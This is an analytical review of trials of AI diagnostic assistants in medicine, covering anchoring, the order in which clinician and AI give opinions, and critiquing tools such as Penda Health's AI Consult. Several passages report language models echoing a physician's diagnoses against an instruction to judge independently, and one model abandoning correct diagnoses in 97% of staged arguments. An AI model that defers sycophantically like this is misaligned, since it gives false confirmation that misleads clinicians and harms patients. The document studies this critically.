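### Cases and scoring that suit a model

Vignettes leave out much of the work that physicians might do better than a model. Someone has already interviewed and examined the patient and decided which findings to record. Goh and colleagues point out that their cases therefore don't test interviewing or data collection, and that a high score for GPT-4 doesn't mean it should diagnose patients without a physician.

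A written summary can give a model a finding that physicians have to spot for themselves. In the chest pain study, physicians saw the heart tracing as an image, and some missed a subtle change in it. GPT-4 could read only text, so it was given a summary that mentioned the change. The researchers doubt that this affected the results, because the patient's risk score would have fallen in the same category either way.

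The scoring may also favour a model. In the management trial, physicians and GPT-4 earned points for reasonable answers and lost none for wrong ones, so longer answers had more chances to score. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that physicians with GPT-4 may have scored higher only because they wrote more. In the 2024 diagnostic trial, the model's lead of 16 percentage points equals about 3 of the 19 available points. A physician could lose those 3 points by listing few findings for diagnoses she had already dismissed, whereas a model fills in every box.

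The pattern across trials fits this explanation. Gains were largest in studies that counted right answers, such as those on rare diseases and chest pain, and smaller in studies that used long rubrics for diagnosis and management. But the tasks differed in many other ways, and the chest pain study had no control group, so the pattern is only suggestive.

NOHARM avoids some of these problems. Its cases came from real consultations and kept much of the distracting detail and many of the gaps in information. The score penalised inappropriate actions, and adjusting it for length barely changed how the models ranked. Models still outscored physicians, who had nearly the same instructions.

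The rubric used by Wu and colleagues could fail to credit a physician's good idea, though, because its list of possible actions came from eight language models. The researchers asked the models for both good and bad recommendations, physicians merged and checked the list, and specialists rated every item. A good idea that none of the models suggested would have had nothing on the list to match. The researchers considered whether their use of general-purpose models had biased the results, and they note that the specialised medical tools outscored those models. But these tools also rely on language models, and they may tend to suggest the same actions.

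None of this would fully explain the 2024 result. The cases in that trial had never been published, so GPT-4 couldn't have memorised them. Scoring also can't explain why the melanoma clinicians or the physicians who used CORA rejected correct answers, because their questions had a single right answer.

### Looking for anchoring in the transcripts

Anchoring is a plausible explanation for why access to a strong model has often helped so little. A physician who has settled on a diagnosis might ask the model questions that assume it, welcome support for it, and discount anything that contradicts it. Transcripts should at least show whether physicians ask such questions, but the published analyses contain very little about this.

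Goh and colleagues saved the chats from the 2024 diagnostic trial but reported only that physicians used the model. In the chest pain study, they identified five types of message, one of which was physicians checking their own knowledge or beliefs. One physician said he believed a certain blood pressure drug was unsafe for the patient and asked whether he was correct. Another asked why a particular drug was not the right answer. The first wanted confirmation, while the second was arguing with GPT-4 or trying to learn from it.

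We can learn little from those messages about how physicians test a diagnosis, because the chats were about choosing a treatment after tests had pointed to a heart attack. The study had also just required the physicians to commit to an answer, which would make anyone more likely to ask whether it was right. Wu and colleagues examined how many messages physicians sent and which recommendations they left out, but neither measure shows whether a physician had told the model what she thought.

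Physicians in the chest pain study changed some of their answers but may still have been anchored, because many of their errors remained. Physicians who saw the white male actor began with an average of 2.1 wrong answers out of four and ended with 1.4, so about two-thirds of their errors remained. Those who saw the Black female actor went from 1.5 to 0.8, so about half remained. Goh and colleagues conclude instead that physicians were willing to change their decisions "as opposed to anchoring on their initial decisions".

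The remaining errors don't prove anchoring. Some of GPT-4's answers in the live chats may have been wrong, and some physicians may have had reasons to doubt it that the multiple-choice format didn't record. The rare disease trial shows how readily physicians change their diagnosis when they have little confidence in it. Only 13% of first diagnoses in the RaDaR group were right, and the physicians raised that to 49% within one session. Anchoring may be much stronger in a case like the invented one, where pneumonia is common, the findings seem to fit, and the doctor sees no need to consider another diagnosis.

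## Does it matter whether the clinician or the AI goes first?

If anchoring is part of the reason strong models help so little, a hospital might reduce it by changing who gives an opinion first. In a first-opinion workflow, the clinician reads the AI's assessment before recording her own. In a second-opinion workflow, she records her own assessment and then consults the AI. Anchoring can occur in either order. The clinician may anchor on the AI's assessment if she reads it first, and a language model's assessment may be biased toward hers if she enters her answer along with the case.

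The first risk showed up in *Do as AI say*, an experiment by Gaube and colleagues. Physicians at every level of expertise often failed to reject wrong advice, and those with less expertise in the task were more inclined to agree with it. One suggested explanation is that the advice anchored them to a diagnosis and drew their attention to the features that fitted it. In a pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues, participants saw the AI's estimate together with the image. On average, they ended up about halfway between their earlier estimates and the AI's, whether or not moving towards the AI's estimate made them more accurate.

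Agreement between the doctor and the AI is less informative when either one anchors on the other. In the earlier illustrative calculation, the doctor was right in 98% of the cases where she and an independent AI agreed, and in 81% if the AI copied her half the time. If the AI goes first and she adopts its answer half the time, she is right in 90% of the cases where they agree.

When the AI is the better diagnostician, copying it would make a doctor more accurate. A trial that measures only accuracy may therefore show better results when the AI goes first, even if doctors then do little to catch its mistakes.

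### Both orders in one trial

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 US physicians, nearly all of them in internal medicine. The AI, a version of GPT-4 with long built-in instructions, gave five possible diagnoses and seven next steps, showed its reasoning beside the physician's, and commented on both. The physicians had an hour for up to six vignettes. The vignettes and the 19-point reasoning grid were the same as in the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues.

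The 27 physicians in the first-opinion group pasted in the vignette and could use the AI from the start. The 43 in the second-opinion group first answered using conventional resources. They then pasted the vignette and their answers into the AI, read its reply, and kept or revised their answers.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
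| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. The plausible range runs from 7.6 points in favour of AI first to 1.7 points in favour of AI second. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

The orders differed more on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions. Physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). These decisions account for only 4 of the grid's 19 points, so the gap is about a third of a point per case, but they would affect a patient most directly. The two groups scored almost the same on the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

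That result modestly supports letting the AI go first when it is usually right, as it was on these vignettes. The AI's advice contained no planted errors, so the trial can't show what effect that order would have when the AI is wrong.

The groups differed in more than order. In the second-opinion group, the AI was supposed to show its comparison of the two opinions automatically, but it failed to do so in 10% of cases. In the first-opinion group, it showed the comparison only on request. A third of the second-opinion physicians never wrote to the AI beyond the required input, compared with 11% of the first-opinion physicians. The researchers also randomized sessions of up to five physicians, not individuals. Their statistical model allowed for differences between physicians and between cases but not between sessions, so the ranges above may be a little too narrow.

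### Where the 75% came from

The trial had no group that used only conventional resources throughout, so the 75% is the average score of the second-opinion physicians' first answers, before they consulted the AI. The second-opinion group's improvement over 75% therefore compares physicians with their own earlier answers, while the AI-first group's improvement compares them with different physicians.

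The rise from 75% to 82% compares the same physicians before and after, so it includes whatever they gained by looking at the case again. That gain was large in the rare disease trial. It was probably smaller here, because these physicians had already used their reference sources for the first answer, but the trial can't show how much smaller.

The 75% and 85% scores come from groups that the researchers formed at random. But the second-opinion physicians knew that they would consult an AI and could then revise, so some may have put less effort into their first answer. It is reassuring that physicians without GPT-4 in the 2024 trial, whose answers were final, had a median score of 74% on the same vignettes. This is only a rough check, because the physicians and graders were different.

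### Which answers changed

In Everett and colleagues' second-opinion group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians consulted the AI, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. (These add up to 147, one more than the number of cases in the analysis.) In eight cases the score rose from zero to the full four points, as would be expected in a successful true conflict.

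Scores fell in 12 cases (8%), which Everett and colleagues take as a sign that AI advice can interfere with good decisions. The losses were small, one point in 11 cases and two in the other. A physician could lose a point by replacing the best diagnosis with a merely plausible one, or by rewriting a next step less well, and might have done either on a second look without AI.

Any false confirmations would most likely be among the 83 cases where the score didn't change. Physicians had full marks in 61 cases before they saw the AI, so at most 61 of the 83 started with full marks. That leaves between 22 and 34 cases in which the physician started with less than full marks and ended with the same score. The transcripts would show in which of these the AI may have endorsed the mistake and in which it may have given good advice that the physician rejected.

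### Did the AI form its own opinion?

The AI had built-in instructions to analyse the case independently "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input information". While running the sessions, the trial's facilitator noticed that the AI didn't seem to do this. The researchers then checked a random sample of 58 encounters, 29 from each group, from two of the six vignettes. They used GPT-4o to check whether each of the physician's three diagnoses, or an equivalent phrase, appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis.

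| | AI hadn't seen a physician's answer (first-opinion group) | AI had seen the physician's answer (second-opinion group) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| AI's list contained all of a physician's next steps | 24% | 52% |

The 3%, or one encounter in 29, estimates how often the AI would list all three diagnoses of a physician whose answer it had never seen. Physicians in the first-opinion group wrote their answers after reading the AI's, so the researchers compared the AI's lists from that group with the initial answers of second-opinion physicians who had worked on the same vignette. The 3% therefore doesn't mean that physicians who read the AI first went on to disagree with it. In the second-opinion group, 14 of the AI's 29 lists included all three of the physician's diagnoses.

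The AI, its instructions and the vignettes were the same in both groups, so this is good evidence that the physicians' answers shaped the AI's list. It doesn't show whether physicians anchored on the AI. It also doesn't show that the AI's advice got worse, because the analysis didn't record whether the diagnoses the AI took from physicians were right. The AI's list had five places, so it could repeat all three of a physician's diagnoses and still have room for two of its own.

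The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the researchers planned the analysis after the trial and used only two vignettes. But Lopez and colleagues found a similar jump when they gave clinicians' answers from this trial to GPT-4o.

The instruction probably failed because a language model receives the whole message before it writes its first word, so telling it to consider one part later doesn't hide that part.

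The copying might explain why the second-opinion group did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps, if the AI gave them poorer advice. Or the advice may have been just as good, and the physicians may have been reluctant to give up what they had written. The researchers could find out by grading the AI's answers in the second-opinion group, but they graded only those from the first-opinion group, to score the AI alone.

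Nearly all physicians in both groups (96% and 97%) said the AI's recommendations increased their confidence in their differential diagnosis. In the second-opinion group, some of that added confidence probably came from seeing their own ideas repeated in the AI's output.

### Radiologists who committed first

An older experiment avoids the copying problem because its AI received only images. *Who Goes First* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each examined the same 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those it rated at 60% or more.

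Eleven radiologists saw the AI's results together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their findings, pressed a button to reveal the results, and could then change their answers. The correct answers were the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists. The two accuracy rows in the table cover only the findings on which Fogliato and colleagues expected radiologists to disagree least.

| | AI shown with the X-ray | Radiologist commits first |
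|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Radiologist reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which the radiologist found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

Radiologists who saw the AI's results straight away followed them more, both when they were right and when they were wrong. Taken at face value, the two accuracy rows mean that showing the AI first gives better results if it is right more than two-thirds of the time, but that threshold is very rough because the differences are small and the experiment had few participants. Overall accuracy was 91% with the AI shown first and 90% with the radiologist first. That comparison means little, because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so marking everything absent would have scored 93%.

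A better test of anchoring compares findings the AI rated just below and just above 60%, its threshold for flagging them. These findings should look much alike on the X-ray, so if radiologists report far more of those just above the threshold, the flag is probably the reason. Radiologists who saw the AI's results straight away reported 20% of the findings rated 55% to 59% and 48% of those rated 60% to 65%, a jump of 28 percentage points. Those who committed to their own reading first reported 25% and 40%, a jump of 15 points.

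The 28-point jump overstates the effect of the flag. Radiologists who committed first made most of their decisions before they saw any flags, so most of their 15-point jump must have another cause. Perhaps findings above the threshold were easier to see. The flag's extra effect on the other group is probably closer to 13 points, the difference between the two jumps.

The anchoring was mostly on non-critical findings. When the AI flagged one, radiologists agreed 76% of the time if they saw the flag straight away and 65% of the time if they had committed to an answer first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Radiologists may look harder for findings that could kill the animal and depend less on the flag. If doctors do the same, whether they or the AI go first would matter most for diagnoses they don't regard as dangerous, including dangerous diseases they have mistaken for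 something minor.

### Committing can make people stubborn

The radiologists who committed first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed only about 5% of their answers. The melanoma clinicians changed 52% of theirs. In the second-opinion group of Everett and colleagues, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose or fell in more than 40% of cases.

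Several things could explain the difference. Only 52% of the AI's flags were correct, so it wasn't unreasonable for a radiologist to ignore most of them. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists also disregarded the AI partly because responding to it meant stopping to reassess and reaffirm work they had just completed. In the melanoma study, the two-week gap may have made it easier for clinicians to change their first answers. The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues received written reasons and had to decide explicitly whether to keep each answer.

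Professional pride may also play a part. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes a randomized crossover experiment with 30 experienced physiatrists (doctors who specialise in rehabilitation), argues that AI advice invites comparison with the doctor's own judgment when it comes after she has made one. A contradiction is then more obvious and can feel like a threat to her standing, especially if she is senior. If that makes her unwilling to change her answer, the advice can't correct a mistake.

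The order also affected how often radiologists said they would seek a second opinion from a colleague. When they reported a finding that the AI had also flagged, they did so 1% of the time if they saw the AI's results straight away and 3% if they had committed to their own answer first. When the AI had not flagged the finding, the figures were 11% and 6%. Radiologists who saw the AI's results first were therefore closer to following Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement, although nobody had asked them to. But their agreement with the AI was also weaker confirmation, because they had already seen its answer when they gave theirs. These percentages are small, with wide margins of error, and some participants never asked for a colleague at all.

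Committing first added little time. The radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in both groups. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians spent 688 seconds per case when they went first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds when the researchers left out six second-opinion physicians who hadn't followed the instructions.

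### Keeping both opinions independent

The dilemma arises because, in the usual workflows, the order determines both when the clinician sees the AI's answer and whether the AI sees hers. Software can separate the two. After the clinician records her diagnosis, the software locks it and sends the model the facts of the case in a new conversation, without her diagnosis or plan. It shows the two assessments side by side only when both are complete, and she then decides whether to change hers. The model could also finish first, as long as its answer stays hidden until hers is locked. Lopez and colleagues recommend only part of this procedure. For models that are easily swayed, they advise clinicians to ask for the model's list before typing in their own ideas, but a clinician who reads that list straight away may anchor on it.

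*If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists' views on ways to reduce anchoring, describes a prototype that hid the AI's reading of an eye image until the doctor had entered a diagnosis, then displayed it for comparison. It was designed this way partly because ophthalmologists had spent less time on images that the AI labelled green, which presumably meant it had found no problem, even though they knew it checked for only a limited number of signs.

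Researchers have tested this arrangement with AI that reads images, both with the radiologists who committed first and, after a two-week gap, with the melanoma clinicians. Among language models, CORA comes closest, because it answered the exam questions without seeing the physicians' answers. But every physician used it that way, so the study can't show whether they would have done worse with a system that had read their answers first.

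The trial by Everett and colleagues can't either, because its AI read the physician's answer whenever it went second. Six physicians departed from the instructions, and a few of them accidentally blinded the AI by pasting in only the vignette, without their answers. There were too few of them to analyse, but they show that the comparison would have needed only a small change to the system. The researchers could have randomly assigned half of the second-opinion physicians to a version that received only the vignette.

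A group without AI would also help measure the effect of a second look. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* includes one in an experiment in which physicians thought aloud as they made their diagnoses. It compares advice given after an initial diagnosis, advice given alongside the clinical information, and no AI advice. The experiment addresses when physicians should see the advice, but not what information the AI should receive.

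How much blinding would help depends on how willing doctors are to change their minds. The next table shows the final accuracy of the illustrative doctor, who is right 70% of the time at first and gives her diagnosis before she sees the AI's answer.

| How often she switches to the AI's answer when they disagree | The model copies her half the time | The model never sees her answer |
|---|---|---|
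| Like the melanoma clinicians (55% of the time when the AI is right, 44% when she is) | 75% | 80% |
| Like the radiologists (5% of the time, whoever is right) | 70% | 71% |

Hiding the doctor's working diagnosis from the model adds about five points if the doctor takes disagreement seriously, but next to nothing if the doctor almost never revises a diagnosis.

Hiding the diagnosis may not be enough to blind the model, because the doctor's summary can also lean towards it, as in the invented pneumonia case. The model would do better with the nurse's admission notes, the vital signs and the test results, before the doctor selects from them. Even those can contain the diagnosis, such as when a triage note mentions suspected pneumonia or someone has ordered an antibiotic. The vignettes in these trials didn't have this problem, because the researchers wrote them without a working diagnosis.

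The model could also defer to the doctor in the final comparison. If the same model writes it, the doctor's answer is in its input and it may play down its own, as several models did when a simulated clinician argued with them. The software could prevent this by showing the model's original list unchanged next to the doctor's and letting her compare them.

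## Can an assistant that criticises a plan do better than one that confirms it?

Even when software keeps the two opinions independent, the doctor still has to work out what is wrong with hers. A critiquing assistant does part of that work by comparing her diagnosis or plan with the patient's findings and with other possible diagnoses, then reporting faults, missing tests and evidence against it. In the invented pneumonia case, a good assistant would point out that the notes contain nothing about the woman's ankles or how she sleeps, that a blood test could help separate heart failure from pneumonia, and that an infusion is risky until the result is back.

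To do this, the assistant has to know what the doctor thinks, and that knowledge draws many language models into agreement.

### Critics before language models

Programs that criticise a doctor's plan date from the early 1980s. Perry Miller developed ATTENDING at Yale. An anaesthetist entered the patient's medical problems, the planned operation and the intended anaesthetic, and the program returned a few paragraphs on the risks of that plan and of the alternatives. At Stanford, Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe adapted ONCOCIN, a program that recommended cancer treatment, because doctors had disliked having to override its recommendations over small differences. In the adapted version, the doctor entered her own plan and the program commented on important differences between that plan and its own.

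HyperCritic, which Johan van der Lei and Mark Musen developed around 1990, read general practitioners' computer records of patients with high blood pressure and criticised the treatment decisions in them, without the doctor having to enter anything extra. Its evaluation compared its comments with those of physicians who reviewed the same records.

Later systems follow the same pattern. *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* describes ASTI 3, which checks prescriptions against five guidelines on cardiovascular risk and explains in writing why a drug is not recommended. The system's developers were planning a randomized trial. In *Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance*, two diabetes experts assessed 172 comments that a system called DiscovErr made about patients' treatment, and both rated 89% important.

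Experts' approval is reasonable evidence that a program can find real faults, but it doesn't show that a doctor would act on its comments. These systems also largely accepted the diagnosis and criticised the treatment. Such a program would compare the pneumonia patient's antibiotic with the pneumonia guideline and might find nothing wrong.

### A table that criticises both opinions

The GPT-4 system that Everett and colleagues tested criticises both the physician's diagnoses and its own. After the physician and the AI have each assessed the case, it produces a table of all the candidate diagnoses. Each row shows whether the physician, the AI or both proposed the diagnosis, and gives the main evidence for and against it.

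"Both" is the least trustworthy entry in that table. When the AI had seen the physician's answer, it often repeated her diagnoses in its supposedly independent list. A physician would naturally read "both" as two separate opinions, but the AI may have taken the diagnosis from her.

In the 10% of second-opinion cases where the table was missing, physicians received the AI's recommendations without the comparison that was meant to make them think. Software could fix this fairly easily by checking each reply for a table and asking again if there isn't one. Automatically checking whether the table's criticism is any good is much harder.

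One physician noticed that the system had wrongly described a patient as having a fever when her temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold. The system immediately accepted the correction and thanked the physician. The correction was right, but the quick concession is reassuring only if the system would have resisted a mistaken one. GPT-4o, a closely related model, abandoned a correct diagnosis in 97% of the arguments that Lopez and colleagues staged.

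Everett and colleagues credit their physicians' gains to the collaborative design, because an earlier trial with the same vignettes and an unmodified GPT-4 had found almost none. That comparison is weak evidence that the critique itself helped. The two trials recruited different physicians, those in the later trial had more experience with AI, and the new instructions changed much more than the table. Both groups in the later trial could see the critique, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect either.

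### A critic that waits for a request

Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has used a language model to criticise decisions about real patients since February 2024. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year supervised internship. In the first version of its tool, AI Consult, clinicians pressed a button to have the model comment on the visit record.

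Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use of the tool grew from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians pressed the button mainly for difficult or unclear cases, sometimes to confirm a diagnosis, and might not use the tool if a case looked familiar. Obong'o and colleagues warn that overconfident clinicians use tools of this kind too little. Anchoring makes this worse, because a doctor who has settled on the wrong diagnosis probably thinks the case is familiar.

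In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked for the most detailed kind of feedback. The reviewers found a safety concern in 547 of the clinicians' initial notes (37%), most often an unsuitable drug. The model mostly or entirely addressed the clinical issues in 97% of the notes, but clinicians changed nothing in 62% of visits. The advice reduced the risk in the initial note in only 118 visits.

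The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and reviewers judged that clinicians had at least partly adopted it in 67 of them (58%). So clinicians seem to have adopted harmful advice more readily than advice that would have corrected their own mistakes, a pattern Agweyu and colleagues call asymmetric adoption.

False confirmation could explain part of the asymmetry. Suppose a clinician writes down an unsuitable antibiotic and the model approves it. A reviewer might count this harmful advice as adopted because the final notes contain the antibiotic, even though the clinician had chosen it herself. The total of 67 doesn't distinguish mistakes the model introduced from mistakes it confirmed. The second most common fault in the harmful advice was leaving out a critical alternative diagnosis (37 visits), and a clinician can hardly adopt that omission unless she had left the diagnosis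 out too.

In one visit, a five-year-old had had a runny nose and snoring for a month. The model criticised details of the plan for managing sinusitis but didn't question that diagnosis or consider enlarged adenoids.

### A critic that interrupts

Penda's second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Whenever a clinician finishes entering the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or drugs and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore, and red as a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing. Unlike the light in the nudge trial, which rated the AI's advice, these colours rate the clinician's decisions.

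Penda first ran the model only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. This was often too late, because the clinician had already explained the plan to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take back. The final version replies in under three seconds on average, and Penda chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models partly for its speed.

Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits, and 108 physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 of those visits. The table covers the main study period, after a month of familiarisation. Its error rates are calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

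| Part of the visit | Visits with an error, no AI Consult | Visits with an error, AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

This is good evidence that the tool improved what clinicians wrote down. It is less certain that they understood their patients better, because the raters saw only the records, and AI Consult encouraged longer notes. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and helped analyse it. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

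The large improvement in history-taking matters most in cases like the invented one. If nobody has recorded the patient's swollen ankles, a model can't use them as evidence against pneumonia, but it can flag that the notes don't mention ankle swelling.

However, Penda had to limit this kind of criticism because, in early testing, red alerts appeared too often for missing parts of the history. Korom and colleagues say these alerts were not unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the clinics' practice too much, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. A busy clinic may be unable to tolerate an assistant strict enough to flag such missing details.

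### The later trial

A trial of patients' outcomes followed almost immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits with unresolved symptoms, a need for emergency care and missed diagnoses.

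Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, plausible range 0.55 to 1.08), or about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but this result could be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

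Expert reviewers again preferred the records that clinicians wrote with the tool. These records had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis (1.28 to 2.36), and the odds ratio for the treatment plan was similar.

Some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from AI Consult. The trial began four days after the previous study ended, in the same network of clinics. If it assigned clinicians afresh, roughly half of its control group had probably just spent 11 weeks using the tool. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians with the tool learned to avoid red alerts, as the share of their visits that began with one fell from 45% to 35%. If control clinicians remembered what they had learned, the trial would make the tool look less useful than it is.

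A tool with a small average effect can still help clinicians catch some important conditions. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinician named Njeri said she "would have missed" a child's condition on any other day. She credited AI Consult with helping her and sent the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. One account doesn't show how often the tool improves a diagnosis, or whether the child's illness would have been found at a later visit.

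### When the critic finds nothing wrong

When an assistant designed to criticise raises no objection, it in effect confirms the diagnosis. In Penda's first design, nothing appeared when the model had no concerns, and clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. Penda added the green tick so that they could move on, which made the confirmation explicit.

Korom and colleagues compared the model's final colour with the physicians' ratings. The next table gives the share of visits with an error in each part of the record.

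| Part of the record | Final colour red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

Raters judged about one in five diagnoses with a green result to be wrong, compared with roughly one in three across all visits. A green result therefore raised the chance that the diagnosis was right from about 68% to 80%. In the earlier illustrative calculation, agreement from a model that copied the doctor half the time was about equally strong evidence that the diagnosis was right.

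The comparison is a little unfair to AI Consult, because some of the errors were probably disagreements between raters, and a rater could mark a diagnosis down for missing a second condition such as anaemia. Even so, a clinician shouldn't treat the tick as strong confirmation. The colour gave her no useful information about tests, although pointing out missing tests is one of the main reasons to have a critic.

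In one patient safety report, a child was misdiagnosed with peptic ulcer and AI Consult didn't suggest an alternative. Korom and colleagues class this as a case in which the tool failed to prevent harm but didn't cause it. That is fair if the clinician would have kept the diagnosis anyway, but if the lack of an alert stopped the clinician from reconsidering, the tool contributed to the mistake.

Penda may already have the data to find out how often that happens. For clinicians in the comparison group, the model ran in a "shadow mode" that recorded its responses without showing them. Researchers could take visits in which the first recorded diagnosis was wrong and the model's response was green, then compare how often clinicians corrected themselves when they saw the tick and when they didn't. Physicians would have to rate the first diagnosis as well as the final one, which should be possible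 because the system logged the record each time the model ran. Since Penda assigned the tool at random, this comparison would come close to the missing test of false confirmation in real patients.

### Ignored alerts and bad objections

In the first weeks of Penda's rollout, 35% to 40% of visits ended with at least one red alert unresolved, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Penda then fixed technical faults, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches, and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool but stayed at 40% among those without it. Diagnosis improved by 6% in the first month, which could have been due to chance, and the improvement later grew to 16%.

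An assistant's criticism can't help a patient if the clinician doesn't see it or act on it. Early in the rollout, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The alerts didn't display reliably at the time, so the clinician may never have seen them. A young adult with chest pain died in the comparison group, where the model's red alerts were hidden. Korom and colleagues judge that both deaths might have been preventable.

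In the later trial, which offered clinicians no extra incentive to follow the tool, six family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged 92% of the alerts mostly or fully safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers judged the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 484 of those, the clinicians had followed some or all of the advice. Presumably, in most of these cases they had fixed part of the problem and left the rest.

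These alerts were far more often sound than harmful, so in Penda's clinics, clinicians ignoring alerts seems to be a bigger problem than clinicians abandoning good decisions because of them. But a red alert could concern something as simple as missing vital signs, which is easier to get right than an objection to a diagnosis. The panel reviewed only red alerts, so its figures don't cover mistakes that the model rated green.

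Criticism can also make visits longer. In the first study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the gap was widest in visits where the model ran many times. But in the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. The extra minutes in the first study may have been the most useful part of the intervention if clinicians spent them on questions they would otherwise have skipped.

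### An agent whose job is to disagree

Some developers build disagreement into an AI system as a fixed role. In MAI-DxO, which Microsoft presented in 2025, a language model plays a panel of doctors. One of them, the challenger, looks for signs of anchoring and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis. Microsoft tested the panel on published cases with no doctor using it, so the results don't show whether a challenger would change a doctor's mind, or whether the doctor would be right to change it.

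An assistant told to object is less likely to end up agreeing with the doctor. But if it objects to every diagnosis, right or wrong, the doctor learns nothing from the fact that it objected.

An assistant that always objects could do serious damage. The illustrative doctor is right about 7,000 of 10,000 patients. Suppose the assistant objects every time and, generously, names the right disease whenever she is wrong. If she responded as the melanoma clinicians did to an AI that contradicted them, she would correct 55% of her 3,000 mistakes (1,650) and abandon 44% of her 7,000 right diagnoses (3,080). Her accuracy would fall from 70% to about 56%. To improve her accuracy, the share of mistakes she corrected would have to be more than 2.3 times the share of right diagnoses she abandoned.

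A real doctor would soon learn to discount such an agent, and would then probably ignore its valid objections. An objection could help her if it gave her something she can check without trusting the agent, such as a finding that doesn't fit or a test that would distinguish two diseases. But an objection can still mislead when every detail is accurate, just as physicians gave up right answers when CORA's passages seemed to support a wrong one.

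A better critic would be allowed to report no serious fault, and would start from a list of diagnoses that the model had made without seeing the doctor's. A second copy of the model could then compare that list with the doctor's diagnosis and write the critique, which would add another call to the model and a few seconds.

### A trial of criticism against agreement

Both groups in the trial by Everett and colleagues received a critique, and the Kenyan studies compared having an AI critic with having no visible AI, so none of them shows whether a doctor does better with a critic than with an assistant that agrees with her.

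A direct test could use simulated patients, so that clinicians have to ask for information and no real patient is at risk from a deliberate false confirmation. Each clinician would interview the patient and record a working diagnosis and her confidence in it. The software would then randomly choose what happens next in that case:

- an assistant makes the best honest case for her diagnosis;
- an assistant with the same model and the same information looks for faults in it, and may report that it found none;
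- she takes a second look for the same length of time without AI.

Because clinicians are randomized after making their first diagnosis, those who started out wrong would be spread by chance across the three conditions. The agreeing assistant is somewhat artificial, since no hospital would knowingly buy one. A fourth condition could use an ordinary assistant that reads the clinician's diagnosis and responds as it normally would, which is closer to what doctors have now.

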